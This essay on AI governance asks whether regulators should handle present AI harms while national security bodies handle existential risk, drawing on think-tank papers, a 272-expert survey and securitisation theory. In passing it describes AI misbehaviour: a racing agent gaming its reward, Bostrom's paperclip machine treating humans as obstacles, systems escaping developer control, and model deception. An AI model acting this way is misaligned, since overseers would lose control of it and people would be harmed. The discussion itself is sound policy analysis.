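# Should AI regulators handle present harms and national security bodies handle existential risk?

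## The proposal and the bodies it would divide the work between

Artificial intelligence (AI) presents governments with two very different dangers. AI systems already hurt people, for example when a swindler uses one to imitate a grandchild's voice on the telephone, or when a company's screening software marks down applicants of one race. Many AI researchers also believe that far more capable systems could one day kill everyone, or take control of the world in a way that people could never reverse. Consumer, financial and data protection authorities have long experience with fraud and discrimination, while armies and intelligence services have long experience with threats to a country's survival. Hence a proposal for dividing the work, which contains three claims:

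1. Regulators should concentrate on the harms that AI causes now.
2. National security bodies should lead on the risk that AI destroys or permanently disempowers humanity.
3. Governments should keep the two kinds of work apart, with separate staff, mandates and information.

A person can accept any one of these without the others. For example, *Are AI existential risks real* (2025), a commentary from the Washington think tank Brookings, argues that policymakers should spend most of their time on present harms, which it considers more urgent, and address the threat to humanity's survival later. It gives intelligence agencies and armies no part in either task. The argument relies on a forecast that dangerous systems were still remote, and AI progress since July 2025 has made much of the evidence for that forecast outdated. Anyone who wants regulators to put present harms first now needs a better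 reason than the belief that dangerous systems are far off.

Reynold Schweickhardt, a fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, comes close to endorsing the proposal's role for security bodies but rejects its role for regulators. In a May 2026 Townhall column, *The Real AI Risk Isn’t Regulation. It’s Strategic Blindness*, he called for a government review of the few frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) that could help attackers target hospitals, power grids or military systems, and described this as basic national defence. He wanted Washington to leave alone pricing software, property management platforms and other everyday algorithms, though these are the tools that draw complaints of present harm. He did not say which agency should conduct the review, and he discussed foreign adversaries and criminals but not extinction.

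A government could separate the work without involving the military or intelligence services, by giving each kind of risk its own civilian agency. *Weighing the Risks*, a 2023 article on the national security law site Just Security, proposes a somewhat similar division. It assigns bias, privacy and similar problems mainly to government, and uncontrollable AI mainly to private laboratories and researchers, with government funding research and setting some controls. This division is looser than the proposal's because the article treats the challenges as compatible and recommends that different groups work on them at the same time.

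### Harms, risks and their causes

Present harms are damage that AI systems already do to identifiable people or groups. In a March 2023 statement, the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023), a research group critical of the industry, gave several cases, including workers who develop post-traumatic stress while filtering the output of AI systems and artists whose work companies take for profit. Identifiable victims, such as these workers, can complain, give evidence and claim compensation.

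A catastrophic risk is the chance of a very large loss of life or property from which humanity could recover, though individual laws set their own thresholds for the term. An existential risk is the chance of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects. In *Catalyzing Crisis* (2024), a paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a defence think tank, Bill Drexel and Caleb Withers distinguish the two by states' ability to respond. They define a catastrophe as an event that demands the highest level of state response and at first overwhelms it, and an existential event as one that overwhelms every state's ability to respond. By these definitions, a financial collapse set off by AI trading systems, or an epidemic from a weapon that AI helped to build, would be a catastrophe.

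The best-known illustration of existential risk from AI is a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which someone tells a machine far cleverer than any human to make paper clips. The machine takes resources from everything else, works out that people may switch it off, and treats them as an obstacle. Nobody has observed anything like this, and the example is meant only to show how a harmless instruction could end badly without malice from anyone.

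Two further terms describe causes of harm. Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system as a tool, such as a criminal gang that uses a model to find flaws in a hospital's software. Loss of control is a situation in which AI systems act against their developers' or operators' intentions and people cannot reliably stop or correct them. Just Security gives the example of an autonomous weapon that goes haywire. Both conditions must hold. Brookings describes an agent that developers trained to collect points in a racing game, expecting it to win the race. It learned to go round in circles collecting points instead. The agent acted against its developers' intentions, but they could turn it off, so they had not lost control of it.

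Misuse and loss of control can each lead to catastrophe. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) gives the examples of biological weapons made with AI's help and advanced systems that escape control. The paper adds that such events have little or no history from which to calculate a probability, and that remedies after the fact may come too late. Ordinary regulation relies heavily on both past cases and such remedies.

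### How a regulator differs from a security body

A regulator is a civilian body that applies published rules to companies. A legislature passes a law, the regulator issues detailed rules under it, and companies can read both before they act. When someone complains or an inspector notices a problem, the regulator demands documents. If it finds a breach, it may order the company to change its conduct, pay a fine or compensate the people it hurt. The company can challenge the decision in court, where a judge decides whether the regulator has misread the law.

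Much of this regulatory system already applies to AI without new legislation. Michael Frank argued this in 2023 in *Managing Existential Risk from AI without Undercutting Innovation*, written for the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank. He wrote that American laws on children's online privacy, securities trading and aviation still apply when an algorithm is involved, and that courts can work out who is liable when an algorithm breaks into a computer. But the agencies may not be ready. In 2019 President Trump ordered them to draw up plans for regulating AI, and by Frank's account only 5 of the 41 major agencies had done so by December 2022.

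A national security body is a defence, intelligence or homeland security institution, or a unit that works mainly for such institutions, often with classified information. It typically produces threat assessments, in which analysts combine intercepted messages, agents' reports and material from allied services to estimate who could do harm, how, and how soon. The assessment goes to a president or a minister, who decides what to do, perhaps in secret. A company mentioned in the assessment may never find out, in which case it cannot appeal.

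Jay Clayton has led both a regulator and a national security body. He chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, from 2017 to 2020. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*, drawing on his official biography, reports more than 2,300 enforcement actions, over $10 billion in penalties and surrendered profits, and over $3 billion returned to investors in those years. Outsiders can check such figures against published cases. Since August 2026 Clayton has been Director of National Intelligence, the president's principal intelligence adviser and the head of the American intelligence agencies, a job with no comparable public tally.

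Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) reported that in October 2026 Trump also put Clayton in charge of a new AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force. The announcement, reproduced in ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026), lists among the task force's other leaders the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (the country's main consumer protection regulator) and a senior official of the Department of War. Having an intelligence chief lead alongside a regulator is hard to reconcile with keeping the two kinds of work separate.

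Some institutions fit neither description. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, tests advanced models for dangerous abilities. It is a civilian body, but it does not issue binding rules or fines, and much of what it looks for mainly interests security agencies.

### From the quarrel of 2023 to "AI security"

The two concerns developed in separate research communities. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) traces the "AI safety" tradition to Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, who analysed machine intelligence as a threat to human survival. It also notes the later influence of effective altruism, a movement that treats reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. Researchers in "AI ethics" worked mostly on systems that companies and governments were already using.

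The disagreement became a public quarrel in the spring of 2023. In March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. DAIR responded within days that the letter dwelt on imaginary digital minds and ignored the exploitation of workers, the theft of data and the concentration of power in a few companies. DAIR called for laws that would force companies to disclose their training data and hold them accountable for their products' outputs. In May two Oxford professors, Mittelstadt and Wachter (2023), also urged attention to present problems rather than what they regarded as science fiction.

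The objection was already in print on 30 May, when the Center for AI Safety released a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited living computer scientists, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) also called it crucial to address the harms people were already feeling, so the organisers were not asking governments to choose between the two. They did not say which arm of government should act, and the comparison gives little guidance because health ministries prepare for pandemics and defence ministries for nuclear war.

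*Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (2023), a critical reply published the next day, called for institutions that would reduce existing risks and, by doing so, be ready for new ones. That summer the journal Nature made two complaints in an editorial, *Stop talking about tomorrow’s AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*. The first was that talk of an all-powerful machine encourages nations to race for it, which suits technology firms and weakens the case for regulating them. The second was that such talk lets a narrow circle of executives and technologists dominate the debate. The first complaint applies with some force to any plan that makes defence ministries responsible for existential risk. In *Nature and the Machines* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price and the historian Matthew Connelly objected that critics like these were treating a current question as one for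 the distant future, and noted that it had already reached the White House and Downing Street.

Others thought this was a false choice. Brauner and Chan argued in TIME in August 2023 that the audits that had exposed bias in facial recognition could also catch systems that subvert human control. The law professors Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, wanted regulators to work on both present and future risks. Arnold and Toner (2024), in *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground*, described how the feud between "doomers" and "ethicists" was helping industry lobbyists who opposed both. They also noted that the ethicists' concerns with labour and race echoed those of the left, while many doomers were closer to technology libertarians or Washington's national security hawks. That affinity may partly explain why some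 people now see security agencies as the natural bodies to handle existential risk.

In February 2025 the United Kingdom renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and later that year the Trump administration removed "safety" from the name of the American counterpart, now CAISI. The Regulatory Review's *Focusing AI Governance on Qualitative Capability Leaps* links the American change to Vice President JD Vance's speech at that February's Paris summit on AI. It explains "AI security" as defence against the new methods of attack that more capable models make possible, which is chiefly a concern with misuse. Brookings observed, with approval, that policymakers in Paris had moved away from existential risk altogether. The new emphasis on security therefore brought security bodies further into AI policy without giving them responsibility for existential risk, which the proposal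 would assign to them.

### Who has argued for something like it

Few people, if any, defend all three claims together. The official text that comes closest to doing so is the White House's *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (March 2026), a set of recommendations to Congress. The administration opposed creating a new federal body to make rules for AI and wanted existing regulators to oversee AI in their own sectors. It asked for stronger action against AI impersonation scams and for protections for children. It also wanted national security agencies to have enough technical skill to understand frontier models and plan for any national security concerns they raise. This is a two-track arrangement, but the document never mentions existential risk or requires the agencies to treat extinction or loss of control as a concern.

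Another version divides the work by level of government. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, proposed that Washington take the highest-stakes safety issues and the states take consumer protection, civil rights and the use of AI in schools and workplaces. In *AI raises the stakes for national security*, Lehane (2026) argued that preventing the gravest harms takes expertise and classified systems that only the federal government has. His company would be subject to the resulting rules and prefers one set to fifty. He also drew his examples from civilian agencies rather than security agencies. He praised CAISI as a tester, and his models for good national standards were those for cars, aviation, food and drugs, which civilian regulators oversee. In *A "patchwork" of AI laws is a feature, not a bug*, Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, argued that Congress should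 set only a minimum standard on existential safety and national security and let states go further.

In his essay for CSIS, Frank wanted new legislation to begin with existential risk while existing agencies picked up "quick wins", such as a rule that campaign advertisements disclose AI-generated content. He put existential risk first partly because it drew support from both parties and partly because even a small chance of extinction justifies spending, as with the $150 million a year NASA spends on tracking asteroids. To guard against extinction, he suggested safety officers in large AI companies and professional certificates like those in aerospace. These are civilian measures, and he did not propose putting a security agency in charge.

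Writing for CNAS, Drexel and Withers made a much fuller argument for involving the security agencies, but for catastrophic risks rather than existential ones. They argued that catastrophic risks are less speculative, closer in time, and often variants of dangers that the US government already ranks as priorities, such as biological attack and nuclear escalation. Those reasons do not apply to extinction, which they set aside as a separate and more contentious debate.

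*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in successive rounds. They gave primary responsibility for most risks to the developers of general-purpose AI and to a broad group of governments, regulators and standards bodies. They did not single out the security agencies either, but "governments" can include their intelligence services, so the result does not show that respondents opposed a role for them. In *Locked Down*, an essay from the summer of 2026, the commentator Anton Leicht described American officials as moving control over AI policy from technology entrepreneurs to intelligence agencies, and expected a clash with everyone who finds that prospect illiberal.

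## Whether present harms and existential risks can be told apart

Under the proposal, before any agency can work on an AI problem, an official must decide whether it resembles hiring discrimination, which would go to a regulator, or human extinction, which would go to a security body. Many problems are easy to classify, but some have features of both, and several researchers argue that present harms could themselves lead to an existential catastrophe.

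### Four scales in one distinction

Researchers used to divide their own field in much the same way, into "near-term" and "long-term" issues. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, compared how different writers used the two terms and found four ideas mixed together:

- Capabilities: whether the problem comes from systems that exist now or from far more advanced ones.
- Impacts: whether the effects on society arrive soon or much later.
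- Certainty: how well people understand the problem.
- Extremity: how large the damage could be.

Each of these is a matter of degree. Some authors even defined "near-term" by one of them and "long-term" by another.

"Present" describes when a harm happens and "existential" describes how bad it is, so a problem can be both or neither. An epidemic in 2030 that killed five million people would be neither, because it lies in the future and humanity would recover from it. Prunkl and Whittlestone also raise questions about problems that come close to being both, such as whether injustices that today's algorithms perpetuate could have irreversible consequences for inequality.

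One public argument about AI went wrong because of confusion between the timing of a risk and its severity. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni cited a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and used it to argue against Bostrom's warning that such AI could threaten humanity's existence. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that the warning did not depend on superhuman AI being close. According to Prunkl and Whittlestone, Etzioni and Bostrom really disagreed about how important and feasible it was to work on the danger immediately.

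The four scales tend to move together, as Prunkl and Whittlestone accept. Anyone who studies the largest possible impacts may have to accept speculation, while the harms of current systems are better understood and mostly smaller. Two categories therefore seem natural. If the pattern had few exceptions, officials could use it to sort issues and make few mistakes. Prunkl and Whittlestone wrote for researchers choosing their topics, not for governments assigning work to agencies, so they did not ask how many exceptions there are or how serious it would be to assign one to the wrong agency.

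### How lesser harms could add up

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) makes the most developed case for an exception. The usual picture, which she calls decisive risk, is an existential catastrophe that happens in one abrupt event, such as a takeover by Bostrom's paper clip machine. In her alternative, accumulative risk, many smaller disruptions build up and weaken the institutions that would normally absorb a shock, until some trigger causes a collapse from which people cannot recover. She compares this to climate change, in which individually trivial emissions add up to a significant total.

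Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs from before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Tailored propaganda has made public debate almost impossible, governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals routinely break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack shuts down power grids on three continents. Already unstable markets crash. People no longer know which announcements to believe, so efforts to restore order fail, and governments absorbed in their own crises cannot coordinate a response. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

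The scenario shows that an official who judges each harm by its own severity could miss a route to catastrophe, but it does not show that the route is likely. The scenario's last step is the weakest. Kasirzadeh considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity's prospects. She replies that today's world is far more interconnected, and cites how quickly COVID-19 disrupted economies everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that a shock can spread quickly, but societies recovered from it, and her hypothesis depends on a collapse from which they would not recover. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter otherwise receptive to accumulative risk, cites an earlier argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely improbable.

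Kasirzadeh wants governments to watch for thresholds beyond which accumulated damage becomes dangerous, but she leaves setting those thresholds to later work and calls for computer simulations to test the hypothesis. Until someone sets them, officials cannot tell whether a biased tool or faked video is a step towards collapse or harms only the person directly affected.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022), in *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, suggest more modestly that some effects of existing AI are existential risk factors. The philosopher Toby Ord uses this term for situations that make an existential catastrophe more probable or leave people less able to respond to one. The standard example is a war between great powers, which might not threaten humanity's survival directly but could push the combatants towards nuclear or biological weapons. Rivalry over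 AI between the United States and China, for instance, may discourage safety precautions and cooperation on other dangers. AI also strengthens companies that states already struggle to control. When Australia proposed in 2021 to make platforms pay for news, Facebook restricted Australian news outlets on its site and Google threatened to withdraw its search engine from the country.

Their argument makes it credible that AI can raise existential risk without reaching human-level intelligence, but they call this a hypothesis and do not estimate the strength of any link in the chain. They also set aside the ways AI might reduce existential risk, so AI's net effect could be to raise or lower it. Almost anything that worsens relations between states or weakens governments could count as a risk factor, and if security bodies handled every such factor, they would be responsible for much of ordinary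 politics.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, describes a slow route to existential catastrophe that needs no sudden takeover. The report on the survey of 272 specialists, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, summarises the reasoning. Economies, states and cultures currently need human labour, thought and consent. This gives ordinary people influence, because workers can strike, customers can stop buying and voters can remove a government. That influence may weaken as AI replaces people in each role. People in general could lose influence over every company and ministry without anyone misusing AI, even if each system did exactly what its owner asked.

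This is a good reason to believe that some human influence depends on people being needed. It is much less clear that people would lose that influence permanently. For that to happen, AI would have to replace them very widely, and they would have to fail to protect their position by law while their votes still counted. If the risk is real, however, it fits the proposal badly, because it is existential but its remedies are largely jobs for civilian bodies. The survey's organisers place the remedies for such structural problems in competition policy, labour protection and governance arrangements.

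### What 272 specialists expected

The survey gives some idea of how specialists see the relation between familiar harms and catastrophe. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see the group's answers and reasons, and may then revise their own. Participants came from 37 countries, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three rounds, which ran between September and November 2025. The questionnaire covered 24 risks, from discrimination to AI systems that pursue their own goals. For each risk in their own field, participants divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

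They did this for two scenarios. Under "business as usual", companies and governments continue their practices and add no new protections against AI risks. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the danger. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it caused, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or civilisation-scale damage to democracy or privacy.

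The panel's average estimate of the chance of catastrophe under business as usual was 10% or more for 18 of the 24 risks. The five risks with the highest expected severity appear below, along with misalignment, meaning AI that pursues goals that conflict with human ones.

| Risk | Chance of catastrophe by 2030, business as usual | With pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 21.5% | 12% |
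| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 18.0% | 11% |
| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competition between developers or states | 16.6% | 7% |
| False or misleading information | 12.8% | over 5% |

The panel's estimates for environmental harm (12%) and inequality and unemployment (11%) also stayed above 10% with mitigations, and no risk fell below 5%. By these estimates, a regulator that worked only on misinformation, job losses and pollution would still be dealing with catastrophic risks.

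The top level of the scale, "catastrophic", includes both a loss of $100 billion and a threat to humanity's existence. The 12.8% for false information may therefore reflect an expensive series of frauds and market panics more than fear for civilisation. The survey does not show which of the 24 risks the panel thought might end in extinction.

The probabilities may also be too high. The participants were experts on AI risk without a proven record in forecasting, and the organisers acknowledge that such experts often assign higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than skilled forecasters do. Earlier forecasting tournaments put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at between 0.01% and 0.35%, but one of them required 800 million deaths for an event to count as a catastrophe, so the figures are hard to compare. Some ratings also rest on few people, with only 34 participants claiming expertise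 in environmental harm.

When the organisers asked all participants which three risks worried them most, weapons and cyberattacks led with only 26.8%, followed by concentration of power with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI and unsafe use came eighth, although the panel had ranked it only twentieth for severity. The organisers suggest that people may weigh concerns that a severity scale doesn't measure, which is a reason for governments not to sort risks by severity alone.

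### Four cases

Four examples show how the scales behave when an official has to apply them.

| Case | When the harm comes | How certain it is | How severe it could be | What system it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A biased hiring tool | Now | Well documented | Lost jobs and income; at worst, lasting exclusion of whole groups | Simple, specialised software |
| A chatbot that harms a vulnerable user | Now | Documented, though the chatbot's part in a given case may be in dispute | Injury or death of individuals | A current general-purpose model |
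| Election manipulation at scale | Now and at future elections | Campaigns are visible; their effect on results is hard to measure | Anything from a misled public to permanent authoritarian rule | A current model, with more capable ones likely to do it better |
| Help with a pathogen | Mostly in the future | Indirect evidence | Possibly millions of deaths | A highly capable general or biological model |

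The hiring tool is the easiest case to classify. Grey and Segerie treat such bias as an individual or local risk, and note that a public database of AI incidents already has more than 1,000 entries, including hiring and lending bias. Even so, one member of the survey panel estimated a 30% chance of severe harm from AI discrimination, because whole groups could be shut out of work, housing or health care. This does not justify involving a security agency, because an equality regulator that stops the discrimination also removes the risk of severe harm.

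The chatbot case seems to belong with a regulator, given its timing, certainty and severity. The definitions in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the survey for general readers, would put it under overreliance, or under toxic content if the chatbot had encouraged the user to do something dangerous. But the model that talks to a lonely teenager may also be able to help an attacker. The survey's organisers point out that a single model can enable cyberattacks, disinformation and weapons development. Changes to the model can therefore reduce several risks at once, but they could conflict if two agencies demanded them separately.

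Election manipulation ranks higher on the severity scale as it grows. The survey's scoring guide rates interference in elections and widespread misinformation as minor, the second of five levels. It rates the breakdown of democratic institutions as severe, and global democratic collapse or permanent authoritarian rule as catastrophic. Grey and Segerie likewise count sustained disinformation that makes collective decisions impossible as a catastrophic risk. Under the proposal, an election regulator would therefore handle the problem first and hand it to a national security body at some unmarked point.

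AI help with making a pathogen fits neither category well. Much of the evidence so far is indirect. Kasirzadeh, for example, cites a 2022 study in which Collaborations Pharmaceuticals examined whether drug discovery software could design poisons similar to VX, which is a nerve agent rather than a pathogen. An AI-assisted epidemic is therefore hardly a present harm, and in most versions it is not existential either. Even the survey's 24 categories did not settle where it belongs. The organisers remark that an AI helping to make a bioweapon plausibly fits both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". Most supporters of the proposal would presumably send the case to the security bodies, but they would do so because it involves a weapon, which is a separate question from how severe the risk is or when it arrives.

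### What a wrong sorting would cost

Defenders of the proposal can accept all this and reply that administrative categories need not be exact. The law sets a voting age even though people mature gradually, and inspectors enforce a numerical limit on water pollution even though the danger rises by degrees. A government needs a rule that works tolerably in most cases, and ministers or courts can settle the rest. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer some support for this view. They knew that researchers had criticised labels such as "near-term AI", but used them anyway because they found them helpful when precisely defined.

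The reply is partly right, since most useful categories have blurred edges. But a clerk can read a date of birth off a certificate, whereas an official sorting AI problems must forecast how bad they will become, using scales that may give conflicting results. Mistakes about a birthday are also limited and easy to correct.

Suppose the official treats a slow route to catastrophe as a set of unrelated present harms. The employment regulator fines the maker of a hiring tool, the election authority has some fake videos taken down, and the data protection authority restricts a surveillance product, but nobody examines the cases together. Kasirzadeh calls this "the risk fragmentation problem", in which separate ways of classifying risk leave gaps where dangers can build up unnoticed. Grey and Segerie add that humanity cannot learn from an existential mistake, so nobody could correct this one afterwards.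 The opposite error, treating a present harm as an existential risk, does less damage overall, but it harms identifiable people. If a security body took over the chatbot case, the injured user could lose the right to complain and seek compensation that a regulator would normally provide.

How long either mistake lasts depends on whether regulators and security bodies share information. When they do, an analyst may notice that several minor cases form a pattern, and one body can pass a misplaced problem to the other. Both become less likely if governments keep the two kinds of work apart, which is the proposal's third claim. Doubts about whether present harms and existential risks can be told apart are therefore a stronger objection to separating the work than to giving each body its own leading task.

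In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) object to a sharp boundary between researchers who study social harms and those who study catastrophic ones. They count a project as AI safety if and only if it aims to prevent or reduce harms from the development and deployment of AI systems. They argue that many researchers would agree with this definition if asked, but in practice often reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems and treat bias, privacy and misinformation as marginal. This narrower usage influences who works together and which experts politicians hear. Harding and Kirk-Giannini want every effort to prevent harm judged on its merits, and they want specialists in social and catastrophic harms to work together more closely and share a place in political discussions of safety.

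The overlap in methods strengthens their argument. Evaluators test language models both for hate speech and for instructions on making dangerous chemicals. Other researchers study a model's internal workings because its outward behaviour may not reveal deception. Outward behaviour may also fail to reveal some forms of discrimination. This overlap is a strong reason for agencies to share testers and techniques, but a weaker reason for them to share powers, because agencies with different responsibilities can use the same methods.

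Kasirzadeh would also divide the work, but between decisive and accumulative existential risk. For decisive risk she recommends central control modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, with international monitoring of advanced AI development and coordinated emergency responses. For accumulative risk she recommends a network of bodies that each watch one sector and share data about emerging patterns, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system. Under her scheme, the bodies that handle discrimination, fraud and privacy would be responsible for part of the existential risk, and they could handle that part only by sharing what they found.

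## Which existential risks are national security matters

The proposal's second claim, that national security bodies should lead on existential risk, assumes that these bodies exist to prevent such risks. No nation is secure if its people may die out, but other parts of government can also handle threats to national security. A failed harvest can bring down a government, for example, but agriculture ministries usually prepare for one. Whether AI is more like a failed harvest or an invasion depends partly on the scenario and partly on how officials choose to describe it.

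### How an issue becomes a security matter

Securitisation turns an ordinary political issue into a security threat. Barry Buzan, Ole Wæver and Jaap de Wilde set out the theory in their 1998 book *Security*, and Critical Legal Thinking's *Key Concept* (2025), a short introduction on a legal theory website, explains its parts. A person with authority, such as a minister, declares that something threatens the survival of a thing worth protecting, usually the state. The declaration is only a "securitising move" unless an audience accepts it. That audience may be the public, or only other members of the political, military or economic elite. If it accepts the claim, the government can take emergency measures that people would not otherwise tolerate, such as suspending civil rights or going to war.

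The one-sentence May 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI was an unusual securitising move. Its signatories declared that all of humanity was in danger, but they were mostly scientists and executives with no emergency powers, and they did not ask governments to use theirs.

The word "existential" can mislead because it does not always refer to human extinction. In securitisation theory, an existential threat endangers the survival of whatever the speaker wants to protect, which could be a form of government, an industry or a local species. A minister who calls foreign hacking an existential threat may mean only that it could bring down the state.

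The attention a threat receives also doesn't have to match the damage it does. Critical Legal Thinking points out that traffic accidents kill far more people each year than terrorists do. Governments accept the accidents, but have used terrorism to justify mass surveillance and wars. Buzan and his colleagues generally preferred to keep issues in ordinary politics, where opponents can contest decisions. Some of their critics reply that climate change is so dangerous that governments should securitise it, because they won't commit enough resources otherwise. Supporters of the proposal could make the same argument about AI.

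Wæver's 1995 essay *Securitization and Desecuritization* defines security problems as those that threaten a state's sovereignty or independence in a particularly "rapid or dramatic" way and leave the state unable to manage by itself. A sudden takeover by an AI system would clearly meet this definition, but the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe would not, at least until its final stages. Wæver also warned that people in power can call an issue a security problem to gain control over it.

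He also thought that the concept of security makes sense only for states, and that no comparable tradition exists for protecting humanity. Others have since tried to start one. Sears (2020), in *Existential security*, proposed a framework for security policy centred on the survival of humanity. Lewis-Jones (2025), in *Addressing humanity's failure to establish existential security*, applies the idea to nuclear weapons and distinguishes it from national security, though the two often overlap. They can also conflict, since a government may build more missiles to protect the country and thereby increase the chance of a war that destroys civilisation. An agency that is good at national security may therefore be bad at existential security, and the proposal would rely on the same agency for both.

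Stritzel (2007), in *Towards a Theory of Securitization*, objected that securitization theory does not specify which audience must accept a claim of threat, or when that audience has been persuaded. Suppose a president convinces a dozen intelligence officials in a closed meeting that a new AI model threatens the country, and the public never hears of it. The government may then act on the threat, but it is unclear whether anyone entitled to accept or reject the claim has done so.

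*High vs. Low AGI* (2025) uses the theory to predict which AI issues will become security matters. People who have used an ordinary AI product know its faults from experience, and can weigh an official's account of a grave threat against what they know. Almost nobody has such experience of a superhuman machine, so people are less likely to dispute claims about one. Public opinion may not follow this prediction. If it does, security agencies could end up handling existential risk because few people can contradict them, whether or not they are the best people for the job.

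Even when existential risk from AI is accepted as a security threat, that does not settle who should be in charge of it. According to *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities* (2026), a comparison of the United States, the European Union and China, talk of existential risk can attract regulatory resources as well as political attention, and governments' responses depend on their existing institutions. A country with strong regulators might respond by strengthening those regulators.

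### Adversaries, accidents and slow change

Security analysts often estimate risk with a formula, which the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applies to AI:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat covers the actors who might cause harm and their intentions and capabilities. Vulnerability covers weaknesses in technology or institutions, and consequence is the damage that follows. For a hospital, the threat might be a criminal gang, the vulnerability an outdated computer system, and the consequence the deaths of patients whose treatment stops.

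Because the terms are multiplied, the risk is zero if any one of them is zero. This works well when there is an adversary. But if a company's own AI system escapes its control by accident, an analyst who looks only for hostile people will put the threat at zero and conclude that there is no risk, however powerful the system is. The Federation avoids this mistake by allowing that an AI system can itself be a threat. In its view, the line between threat and vulnerability blurs, because weak oversight of a powerful system could let the system itself become a threat.

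Governments sometimes treat dangers without an adversary as security matters. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) lists pandemics, along with terrorism and military conflict, among the acute national security threats that the US government has experience preparing for. A pandemic can start without anyone intending it, but it has a recognisable beginning, after which officials can count cases and decide on a response. Slow structural change, such as the gradual replacement of human workers and decision-makers, may have no such beginning, because it results from millions of separate decisions that each seem reasonable.

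The table applies these distinctions to six scenarios. One is the theft of model weights, the numbers set in training that determine how a model behaves. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model without the developer's permission. A capability test measures what a model can do, for instance by asking it to break into a practice network. The last column covers the United States after two presidential directives of June 2026, Executive Order 14409 and National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11). The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises both.

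| Scenario | Is there an adversary? | Could a capability test reveal the danger? | Do US security bodies have a mandate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A state's cyberattack | Yes | Largely, if testers can get hold of a comparable model | Yes; defending networks is part of their core work |
| A terrorist pathogen | Yes | Partly; a test can show that a model gives useful advice, but not that a group could act on it | Yes, alongside health agencies |
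| Theft of model weights | Yes | No; the danger depends on the company's defences, though a test shows what a thief would gain | Yes; NSPM-11 tells defence and intelligence chiefs to help companies protect data centres and advanced AI |
| A developer's own system escaping control | No human one, though the system may act like one | Partly; a test can show that a system is able to escape, but less reliably whether it would | Clear only for systems that security agencies adopt themselves |
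| A race between states | Each state regards the other as one | No; the danger lies in how governments and companies behave | Yes, to compete; agreements to slow down are largely work for diplomats |
| Gradual loss of human influence | No | No | None that is evident |

National security bodies have the clearest mandates for scenarios that are mostly not existential by themselves. A cyberattack that shut down a country's power grid could kill many people, but humanity would recover. Stolen AI model weights are dangerous mainly because of what the thief might do with them. An engineered pathogen is the most likely exception, since in the worst case it could threaten human survival.

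The mandate is much less clear for loss of control, the scenario that some researchers fear most. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) consider it the default outcome if companies soon build AI that greatly surpasses humans, and think it would probably end in extinction. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that wants governments to be able to halt frontier AI development worldwide. Many experts think the danger is far smaller. But anyone who wants security bodies to handle existential risk presumably wants them to handle this scenario above all.

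### The case that all of these are security matters

The best-known attempt to put the whole subject before American security officials began in the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which has teams working on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. In October 2022 the bureau invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to add AI to the list. Gladstone AI, a four-person company, won the $250,000 contract and spoke to more than 200 officials, experts and employees of AI companies. It delivered a 247-page report in February 2024. TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI* described the contents two weeks later.

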